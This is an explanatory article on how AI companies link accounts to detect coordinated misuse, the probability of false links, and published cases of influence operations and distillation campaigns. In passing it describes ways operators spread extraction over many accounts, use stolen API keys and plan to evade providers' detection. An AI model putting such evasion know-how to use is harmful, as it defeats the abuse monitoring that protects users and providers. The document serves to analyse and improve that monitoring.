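# Guilt by association in linking accounts to detect coordinated misuse of AI services

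## What is account linking, and when does it become guilt by association?

Account linking means connecting accounts on an online service through features they share, such as a payment card, a network address or a habit of sending near-identical requests. Banks and social media platforms use it against fraud and fake profiles. Companies that sell access to AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use it to look for coordinated misuse, which is prohibited use of an AI service spread over several accounts that serve a common purpose. That purpose might be a scam, work on a weapon, the covert resale of access to the model, or an influence operation, which is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it.

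People also share cards, networks and habits for ordinary reasons. Families share a router, employers pay for their staff's accounts, and students on the same course ask the same questions in the same week. Account linking becomes guilt by association when a provider treats the sharing itself as proof that everyone involved did something wrong.

### What a provider can see

A provider knows a lot about a consumer account before anyone reads a prompt. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers the holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also covers the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), dates and times of access, the browser, device identifiers, prompts, uploaded files and information from outside security partners. Two accounts under different names can therefore still match on a payment card, a laptop or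 when they are used.

Much business use runs through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer is usually an organisation, and its software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works much like a password. Many people may use that software under a single key. OpenAI recommends in *Safety best practices* that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for a single end user, but does not require one. Without these codes, all the requests appear to come from one customer, and the provider cannot easily tell which person sent which request.

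Prompts are the most informative evidence, but they are often kept for the shortest time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect against harm. These logs may include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text by risk. Some approved customers can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Without prompts, an investigator is left with billing and connection data, which show how people reached the service and paid for it but very little about what they did there.

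### Why judging one account at a time fails

The simplest way to police an AI service is to check each request and refuse the harmful ones, which works when the harm is obvious from the request itself. A provider can also look at one customer's behaviour over time, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models it hosts. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, the system scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether recurring conduct suggests intent. Neither approach does much against an operation in which every request looks ordinary and no account sends many.

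A request for a warm message from an engineer working abroad could be for a short story or for a real engineer to send his girlfriend, so no single request like this would reveal a romance scam. But if fifty accounts paid for with the same card all ask for such messages every morning, the pattern is harder to explain innocently, and a scam becomes a serious possibility.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates the same point with a real prompt pattern. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst "may seem benign on its own". But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill, and to Anthropic this looked like a competitor collecting answers to train its own model. Anthropic linked such accounts partly by their shared payment methods, synchronised timing, IP addresses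 and request metadata.

OpenAI has met the same limit in protecting customers' privacy. Its older safety systems for Zero Data Retention customers judge each interaction separately. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for instance when bad actors "coordinate across accounts". It previews automated checks that compare related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

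### Links, clusters and four ways to count mistakes

A link is an observed feature that two accounts share, such as a payment card, and that someone treats as evidence of a connection between them. A cluster is a group of accounts connected by links, either directly or through other accounts. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C have nothing in common.

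Investigators often start from a seed account, which they have already judged abusive, such as one that wrote fraudulent bank emails. They then follow links outward, and each step from one account to the next is called a hop. In the example above, C is two hops from A.

An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts. A false link is a link between accounts that share neither an operator nor an operation. For example, the accounts of two strangers on the same café wifi share an IP address, but it would be wrong to infer from this that the accounts are connected.

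Four more terms describe how well a flagging method performs. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and a linking rule flags 500 accounts, of which 400 are abusive.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all accounts that are abusive, before any evidence about a particular one | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that are in fact abusive | 400 of 500, or 80% |
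| Recall | Share of abusive accounts that the rule flags | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent accounts that the rule wrongly flags | 100 of 999,000, or about 0.01% |

The 100 innocent accounts flagged by mistake are only about one in 10,000 of all innocent accounts, but they make up one in five flagged accounts.

Precision can also be much higher than recall. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) planted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat logs to test software that looks for groups of accounts whose questions are jointly unusual. When one of the detectors fired, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it had found only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, a result Khilar calls "a pointer for review, not a full list".

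The 94% precision is unlikely to carry over to a live service. Planted accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At that base rate, a detector could wrongly flag far more innocent accounts for each one it correctly identified.

### Three conclusions that people draw from one link

Suppose the link is real and two accounts did pay with the same card. An investigator might conclude any of the following:

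- Common operator: the same person or organisation controls both accounts.
- Common operation: two different operators are working towards one purpose.
- Personal wrongdoing: the holder of the second account did something wrong.

A hypothetical design firm has ten employees, each with an individual account and a private password. The firm pays for all ten accounts with one company card but has no access to any of them. The shared card is strong evidence that the accounts are linked, but a provider would be wrong to conclude that they have a single operator, because each is controlled by a different person.

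Now suppose that Marta, who does the marketing, uses her account to invent customer reviews and posts them under false names. She asks her colleague Jonas to translate them into German, and he does so with his own account, believing they are genuine. Marta and Jonas are two operators serving one operation, so the common-operation conclusion is true, but it doesn't show that Jonas did anything wrong. To show that, a provider would need evidence beyond the card of what he himself knew or did, such as a prompt in which he makes up a reviewer's name.

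The other eight employees have no part in the reviews. If the provider bans everyone on the card, it removes ten people to stop one wrongdoer, a precision of 10%.

Providers care most about whether the same person operates both accounts. This is reasonable, because if one person controls both, that person is responsible for what happened on either, and no guilt passes from one person to another. The problem arises when a provider has only thin evidence of a single operator but issues a ban as though the evidence were conclusive.

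Sometimes the inference fails before any accounts are linked, because the holder of the seed account is innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who ran their operations on API keys stolen from the company's customers, so the activity appeared to belong to the keys' legitimate owners.

Research on social media also separates coordination from harm. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, point out that protests, boycotts and ordinary online communities depend on coordination just as disinformation campaigns do. They also describe how Facebook's definitions changed from 2018, when the company targeted groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. By 2021 it had added a category for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to cause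 harm. Fake identity is separate from harmful purpose, and evidence that accounts are coordinated doesn't establish either one.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that methods for finding coordination have done well, but attempts to tell harmless coordination from harmful have had only limited success. AI services seem likely to face the same problem, since their innocent users coordinate too. Khilar's examples are a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems and company scripts that send templated prompts from several accounts.

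### A lead or a verdict

Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, a guide for student writers, describes the fallacy as connecting an opponent to a bad person or a demonised group to discredit the opponent's argument. The guide adds that the association can be factually accurate. In account enforcement, guilt by association means treating the link itself as proof of wrongdoing, so a provider can make this error even when its data is flawless. Everyone in the design firm did share Marta's card, but there is no reason to think that sharing it shows what they did.

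The alternative is to treat the link as a reason to look further. A reviewer who starts from Marta's account follows the card to nine others, then examines each one separately, checking whether the prompts have anything to do with reviews and whether the logins suggest one person or several. Eight of the accounts would probably take a few minutes to clear, and Jonas's would take longer. A fair test of whether the provider uses links this way is whether the review ever changes the outcome, because it is only a formality if every linked account is banned whatever the reviewer finds.

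A link is still useful evidence. A shared card can justify suspicion, and several independent links combined with matching conduct may make a strong case. But it is a mistake to conclude from a link alone that an account is taking part in misuse.

Providers also act against whole organisations without accusing each member, which treats an account's membership as more than a lead but less than proof of guilt. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that an entire organisation may temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organisation has not supplied per-user identifiers. If it has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar process for GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email, and it loses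 access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

Anthropic counts warnings across a customer's entire API account. It also tells Claude users that their own account can be in good standing while an organisation they belong to is on hold. This distinction keeps a hold on the organisation from being treated as a finding against the individual, but an employee who needs the organisation's access to work is still locked out.

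### Why providers need links, and why critics worry

The case for linking accounts is strong. If a provider bans accounts one at a time, the operator can keep using the others or open new ones, and Anthropic has described networks in which a new account replaces each banned one. Some operations can't be detected without links, so a provider that stopped linking accounts would in practice be choosing to let those operations run. Links can also protect people. A safety identifier lets a provider block one user without blocking that user's colleagues, and a connection from an address that a key's owner has never used may help show that someone else used the key in an attack.

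Critics worry that a mistaken inference about a cluster of accounts can harm everyone in it rather than a single customer, including people whose own conduct nobody has examined. The affected users usually cannot see which feature connected them to an offender, so the connection is hard to dispute. Critics also object on moral grounds to making anyone answer for another person's acts. OpenAI accepts that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

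The fear of losing many accounts at once also has a real basis. In April 2026 a company lost more than 60 Claude accounts in one suspension. When service returned, the only apparent explanation was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. It is unclear whether a link between accounts played any part, but anyone banned over such a link would recognize the company's complaint that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form.

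## Which signals connect two accounts, and how much does each one prove?

A shared feature is strong evidence that two accounts have the same operator when accounts with the same operator often share it and strangers' accounts rarely do. People who run two accounts often use one home connection for both, but tens of thousands of strangers share a connection on a university network, so a shared connection is weaker evidence there. Providers look for many such features, or signals, and each has innocent causes.

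### What each signal measures

A shared payment method shows who pays for two accounts, which is not always the person who uses them. Families, employers, and agencies that manage clients' subscriptions put several people on one card. If a thief opens accounts with a stolen card, the card's real owner also appears connected to the thief.

A shared IP address shows that two accounts used the same internet connection, possibly months apart. Homes, offices and mobile networks put many people behind one address, and internet providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. Some groups of users depend on crowded addresses far more than others and are therefore more likely to be falsely linked. Okta, a company that sells login software, reported in a 2026 analysis of fraudulent sign-ups for AI services that malicious traffic can also arrive through ordinary household connections, which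 makes those connections risky to block.

Device and browser signals can be more specific. A browser sends its name, version and the user's preferred languages to every website the user visits, and an app may add an identifier for the device itself. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, combined browser details with the IP address to decide which chatbot conversations came from the same person. They note that this method can count one person with two devices as two users. It can also count two people as one, for example in an office where everyone has the same laptop model and settings. Even a device identifier can link strangers if they use the same library computer or one buys the other's old phone.

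Registration details include the email domain, the phone number and the time of sign-up. Okta examined an AI video service with a free trial and found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up from 251 IP addresses. The sign-ups included throwaway email domains, which Okta took as a sign of mass-produced fake identities. But some people use throwaway addresses to avoid spam, and a class registering together at a training day also produces a burst of sign-ups from one IP address. A time zone is a much weaker signal. According to Okta, Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and has said it will remove it. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, so a match on that feature is almost no evidence that two particular accounts are connected.

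Timing can reveal accounts that start, stop or change what they do at the same time. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was spreading work over many accounts partly because the accounts' traffic was synchronised. It also saw MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. But ordinary customers also switch to new models, and many companies schedule their automatic jobs for the same hour of the night.

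Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as which software sent it. Some of it must be very specific, because Anthropic used it to trace accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at the AI company Moonshot. Other metadata shows only that two customers use the same popular program.

Prompts can match in their exact wording, their structure or the writer's habits. Even an identical 400-word prompt is weak evidence that two accounts are connected if thousands of people copied it from the same tutorial.

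### Turning a match into a probability

Statisticians had to solve a similar problem long before AI services existed, when they compared two files and needed to know which records described the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's national statistics office, worked out the standard method in 1969. For each feature, such as a surname, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, compare two probabilities. Applied to accounts, they are:

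- m, the chance that two accounts agree on the feature if they have the same operator
- u, the chance that they agree if they have different operators

The weight of a match is m/u. A weight of 1,000 means that agreement is 1,000 times as likely between accounts with the same operator as between accounts with different operators. Fellegi and Sunter use the logarithm of this ratio, which gives the same result but lets them add the weights of several features instead of multiplying them.

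Rare values count for more, because strangers seldom share them by chance. Winkler's US Census Bureau paper, *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, gives the example of surnames, where a rare one distinguishes people better than a common one. Similarly, an IP address shared by four accounts is stronger evidence that they are connected than one shared by 50,000.

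The method classifies pairs with a high enough total weight as links and pairs with a low enough one as non-links. Pairs in between are "possible links", which people have to check by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates someone is willing to accept, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

A weight alone doesn't give the probability that two accounts share an operator. For that, an investigator also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds before looking at any signal. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, considers the method easier to interpret in terms of such probabilities. The calculation is short:

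odds after the match = prior odds × m/u

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and the odds that two accounts share an operator are 1 in 10 million. An investigator has an abusive account and finds a second account that used the same IP address. Assume accounts with the same operator share an address half the time, so m is 0.5.

If 4 accounts use the address, u is 4 in 100 million and the weight is 12.5 million. Multiplying the weight by the prior odds gives odds of 1.25 to 1, or a probability of about 56%. If 50,000 accounts use the address, u is 1 in 2,000 and the weight is 1,000. The odds are 1 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.01%.

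The investigator now notices that both accounts use the same prompt template, which only 1 account in 10,000 uses. If m is 0.7 for this signal, its weight is 7,000.

| | Address used by 4 accounts | Address used by 50,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shared address | 12,500,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of a common operator | about 56% | about 0.01% |
| Weight of the shared template | 7,000 | 7,000 |
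| Probability after both signals | over 99.9% | about 41% |

The same two kinds of evidence make it almost certain in one case that the accounts share an operator, and less likely than not in the other. A provider that automatically banned accounts for sharing an address and a template would miss this difference.

The prior odds matter as much as the signals and are easy to get wrong. Odds of 1 in 10 million among 100 million accounts mean that the average account shares its operator with about ten others. Very few real customers have that many accounts, but a few huge networks can raise the average. Anthropic has described one with more than 20,000 accounts, and three of that size would produce this average. For a customer with just one other account, the prior odds are closer to 1 in 100 million, and the address that 4 accounts use then gives an 11% probability that the two accounts share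 an operator, instead of 56%. An investigator who starts from an account in a known network could reasonably use higher odds.

A provider can estimate u for an address by counting the accounts that use it. Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs of accounts that the provider has already confirmed share an operator. Past bans are a poor substitute for confirmed pairs if some of the bans were mistakes.

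Outsiders have little evidence for judging how much each signal proves. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of software that spreads requests over many accounts, notes that providers mention tools for finding coordinated accounts but do not explain how they work. It quotes a false positive rate below 0.1% for classifiers that ban accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. That figure describes classifiers as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a shared card or address contributed.

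### When two signals have one cause

Multiplying the weights of the address and the template is correct only if strangers who share one are no more likely to share the other. Fellegi and Sunter explicitly make the same assumption about names and addresses, that if two records belong to different people, an accidental agreement on one is independent of an accidental agreement on the other.

The rule often fails in real data. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives the example that different people with the same first name are more likely to share a surname than those with different first names, because names vary by ethnicity.

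Suppose the address with 50,000 accounts belongs to a university, and the template comes from a lecturer who gave it to 300 students. Across the whole service, 1 account in 10,000 uses the template, but on the university's network 300 accounts in 50,000 do, or 1 in 167. So the weight of the template falls from 7,000 to about 117, and the probability that two of these students' accounts have the same operator falls from 41% to about 1%.

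The same thing can happen at the small address if a company of four people gives everyone the same template. The template will appear on all four accounts whether one person runs them or each employee has their own, so it has a weight of 1 and the probability stays at 56%. An investigator who multiplied by 7,000 would conclude that one person almost certainly runs all four.

Multiplying the weights of signals that share a cause overstates the evidence, and each added signal makes the error larger. Two accounts can share a card, an address, a laptop model, working hours and a template because their users have the same employer. If each of these five signals has a weight of 100, multiplying them gives 10 billion, which would turn odds of 1 in 10 million into 1,000 to 1. But if they all come from the employer, the last four add nothing once the investigator knows about the first. The correct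 weight is then about 100, and the probability of a common operator is around 0.001%.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an investigator has to ask how often strangers who share one signal also share the other. A card and an address from the same office should count roughly as one signal. A rare spelling mistake that appears in both accounts' prompts, but in nobody else's at that office, would be new evidence.

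### How well does text identify an operator?

By 2024, Anthropic was using the content of conversations to find suspicious groups of accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an AI model summarises each conversation and software then groups the summaries by meaning. The software uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

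Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also found accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio cluster alone, because the cluster might include innocent users.

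In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. This shows that it can recognise topics, but two strangers who are each planning a wedding also belong in the same category. To show that two accounts have the same operator, a provider needs a signal that is more specific to a person than the topic.

Writing style may help connect two accounts. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset, and trained software to recognise the users. Given a new prompt from one of about 828 people it had trained on, the best version identified the right person 64% of the time. Word choice was more useful than meaning. Broader habits alone, such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the right person only 25% of the time, because people write differently when they switch tasks.

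The 64% success rate comes from a test in which the right answer was always among the 828, which investigators usually can't assume. When Patel and colleagues added prompts from outsiders and set the threshold so that 1% of the outsiders' prompts wrongly matched someone, the most successful version recognised only about 20% of the genuine users' prompts. At a false match rate of 0.01%, no version recognised more than 6%.

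These false match rates are for a search through all 828 profiles. At the 1% setting, an outsider's prompt therefore has roughly a 1 in 83,000 chance of matching one particular profile, which gives a match a weight of about 17,000. That is more than twice the weight of the template in the worked example, but on the imaginary service such a match would still leave only about a 0.17% probability that the two accounts share an operator.

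The labels are also uncertain, since Patel and colleagues treated each IP address as one user. They argue that shared and changing addresses made the task harder, so better labels would improve the results. But some of *PromptPrint*'s success may come from recognising repeated templates. Pham and colleagues, who used a larger edition of WildChat, removed conversations from different users that began or ended identically, because most came from bots. The filters in *PromptPrint* don't include this step.

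Pham and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which some of the people being searched for have no earlier account. They took more than 175,000 conversations from over 25,000 users and tried to match the most recent quarter to users from the earlier part. The software correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of AI coding assistant users with a known history, and for about 10% of WildChat users with one. Random guessing reached at most 5% and 1% respectively.

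The coding result covers only about 30 people, and both results have a false acceptance rate of up to 10%, meaning that as many as one in ten people without a known history had a conversation matched to somebody else. At that rate, checking a million new customers would link up to 100,000 of them to a stranger's account. Matching may be accurate enough to worry someone who wants privacy, but it is much too inaccurate to justify a ban.

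Pham and colleagues also used software to group conversations by author without any known accounts for comparison. The software scored 0.4–0.6, and simple baselines scored 0.1–0.3, on a scale where 1 means that each group contains all of one author's conversations and no one else's.

The content of people's posts can reveal more than their writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used language models to extract details such as jobs and interests from online posts, search for people with similar details and compare the best candidates. They searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They found 45% of them with the match threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were correct.

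All 987 people really did have a Hacker News account, and all had linked to their LinkedIn profile there, before the researchers removed the links. Lermen and colleagues show that precision can fall sharply when most of the people in a search have no match to find:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, T is the share the system matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to someone anyway. Suppose T is 45% and W and F are both 0.5%. Precision is then 99% if everyone has a match, 47% if 1 person in 100 does, and below 1% if 1 in 10,000 does.

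A stricter threshold helps. In a separate test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that they could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision when only 1 person in 10,000 has a match. That would require a false match rate of about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of them produced a false match, the true rate could plausibly be 1 in 2,000, which would put precision below 2%.

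Newer models can sometimes name an author without any accounts to compare. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 private peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models identified who wrote anonymous scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

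These results are of limited use for linking ordinary accounts, because the models did well with people whose public writing they had probably seen in training, and most customers of an AI service have published very little. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. Customers' prompts are also short. In the study by Pham and colleagues, the median WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user. Desai and colleagues found that models did poorly on text that appeared to be AI-generated, which people often paste into their prompts.

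Weak details can identify someone when combined. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched anonymised ChatGPT logs from a group of at most 12 people. Rough location, affiliation, job, research topic and the dates of events each fitted several people, but together they led the agent to one member, and the researchers confirmed the match. One success in such a small group doesn't give an error rate. The details also overlap, since an employer often determines a person's city and research topic. An investigator who multiplied their weights as if they were independent would count the employer several times.

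## How do AI companies use links to expose influence operations and covert resale?

Investigators at an AI company usually start from one lead, look for other accounts connected to it, trace the content to where it appeared in public, and then try to identify who is responsible. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a shared device may show that one person runs three accounts, but not who pays that person.

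### From a first lead to a cluster

Leads often come from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT. WhatsApp supplied the lead for the Cambodian scam ring described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In other cases, the company's own detection systems found the first account.

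An outside lead is especially useful for requests in what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls the "gray zone", such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

The next step is to find the other accounts. Sometimes a nearly unique identifier provides most of the evidence. In a phishing case, OpenAI (2025) noted that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Unless someone had broken into the mailbox, that connects the account directly to the attack.

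Repetitive behaviour can be almost as distinctive. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a political party. A custom program called "fake_news_3.py" requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the 29 accounts, but few unrelated people would request fake news in exactly those quantities.

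Another cluster shared no account infrastructure. Its members promoted the MEK, an Iranian opposition group, and Anthropic connected them through an AI agent they all used. The agent's memory files held lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and every workspace followed the same playbook. At least four members worked for media outlets of the MEK's political front. Anthropic thought someone was probably directing the cluster centrally but couldn't verify this.

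This is good evidence that several people worked on the same operation. It is weaker evidence about each person, because newsrooms also have style guides and lists of approved sources. The operation's worst conduct was copying a real activist's Telegram account and talking to his contacts in his name. A member who only edited articles may not have known about that.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it assembled its two Chinese clusters of June 2026. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators of the first cluster posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the operators of the second produced comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but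 never China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Both clusters wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. These two signals prove little, and both follow from being in China. OpenAI blocks access from there, so anyone who wants to use ChatGPT needs a VPN, and most people there write in Simplified Chinese. A student in Chengdu using ChatGPT to polish an essay would match on both. The requests themselves must have been the main evidence, unless OpenAI also had technical links that it didn't publish. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were in each cluster, which features connected them, or what first drew its attention.

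This secrecy makes sense because operators who study detection closely would learn a lot from a published list of signals. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators, for example, had written a report on how to create backup accounts and separate their activities so that Facebook would not detect coordination. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking whether every account it banned belonged in the cluster.

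### Following the content off the platform

An AI company can often see an operation while the operators are still building it, but Anthropic says it can no longer see the operation once it is live. Investigators then search social media and news sites for the text their model produced. A long passage that matches word for word is strong evidence that the published text came from the account. Anthropic found such a match on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. Even so, the text may have been written and posted by different people, such as a contractor and a client.

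In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI followed the links one step further. It had found posts from the ChatGPT cluster on a set of apparently fake X accounts. It had also noticed a second set of X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that a leak of their ChatGPT data had harmed them. None of the second set seemed to have posted anything OpenAI's models had written, so OpenAI could not link them to the cluster by matching text.

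OpenAI relied on behaviour instead. Accounts in the second set reposted a post that one of the banned ChatGPT accounts had generated. On another occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. This would normally be weak evidence, since thousands of strangers may quote a popular post, but OpenAI checked all the accounts that quoted this one and they all looked fake. They dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all independently. OpenAI concluded that the two sets were "likely" part of one network.

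That is a reasonable conclusion, though the suspensions mainly confirm that the accounts were fake. A commercial service that rents out fake accounts could have worked for two separate customers and left the same traces. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, so independent confirmation is more desirable than usual.

OpenAI was more careful about a second overlap. The X account that posted one of the Trump cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from "Nine-emdash Line", an earlier Chinese operation, had shared the same images. OpenAI calls this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations". OpenAI is right, because anyone, including a sympathiser or a rival contractor, can copy a public image. But it adds that the overlap "reinforces the impression" of a wider nexus of Chinese activity on X, and readers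 may well remember that impression without the caveat.

The public side of an operation is sometimes much larger than the AI use that exposed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The posts led investigators to the institute's website and a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles, but 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. One page called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname, and a German or English speaker would be very unlikely to use the word.

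Outsiders could check part of this. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at least three of the Council's current and former experts appeared on the website, and none had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who hadn't known about it either. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank.

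These checks support the finding that the website misused people's names. They don't test the claim that its promoters were in Russia, which rests on account data held by OpenAI. The checks also show that a public association can be weak evidence of involvement, since the experts' names and photographs linked them to an influence operation they had never heard of. OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

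### Seventy news sites and one account

Anthropic's most detailed infrastructure case involved about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on their posts.

The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on a single deployment, roughly one installation of the software that runs them. An identifier for that deployment connected the whole network to one Claude account. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence than a shared server, because thousands of unrelated websites can sit on the same server, but whoever controls a deployment can normally change every site on it.

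Shared hosting alone doesn't prove that one operator controls what the sites publish. A web agency might build sites for 70 local shops and run them all from one deployment without deciding what any shop publishes. Here, Anthropic's other evidence makes it very likely that one operator controlled both the sites and their content. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. The Claude account's prompts also specified a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

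Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but does not explain how it identified the company. It could not confirm who had paid for the work. It saw signs of one or more customers with a stake in the Congo conflict, partly because 318 articles covered the country and usually took its government's side. Those articles are weak evidence about who the customers were, because they make up under 4% of the total and the network wrote for opposing political camps elsewhere. The deployment identifier can't reveal the customers either, since a client who pays an agency to publish propaganda may have no access to the websites.

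### Naming who is responsible

Operators often reveal who they are because they use chatbots for office work. The users of three Iranian accounts reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but this did little to hide them because they named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Their documents also carried the institutions' branding, and public sources confirmed some of the people's positions.

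OpenAI's "Dark Clark" case from October 2026, one of two in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also relied on the operators' own paperwork. Russian operators had invented a woman called Mia Clark to head the Social Research Center, which posed as a think tank in Latin America. They used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wage scales, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). From this, OpenAI inferred that they probably controlled the center rather than working for it or observing it. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators' updates to their bosses also gave information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

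The center also employed real researchers in Latin America and published more than 60 articles, many of them original. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes the researchers "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith. They shared an employer, a source of money and a project with the operators, so every link between them and the operation was real. An investigator who followed those links would correctly find a common operation, but would be wrong to infer personal wrongdoing from them.

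The same reports were less reliable about who stood behind the operators. The most likely candidate was Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business. The operators asked ChatGPT about it far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had connected to it, such as an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) notes that the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Boasts to a boss are poor evidence of who did something, whereas a pay scale is better evidence because there is less reason to invent one. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran the operation, and named no government agency.

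In most of these cases, the companies are more confident about the accounts than about the people who commissioned the work:

| Case | What the company concluded | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Operators were likely a team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | The company's name |
| Tech and Tariffs | Accounts likely supported activities aligned with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party | Which institution the operators belonged to |
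| Dark Clark | Russian operators likely controlled the research center | Whether Politology or a state agency was behind them |
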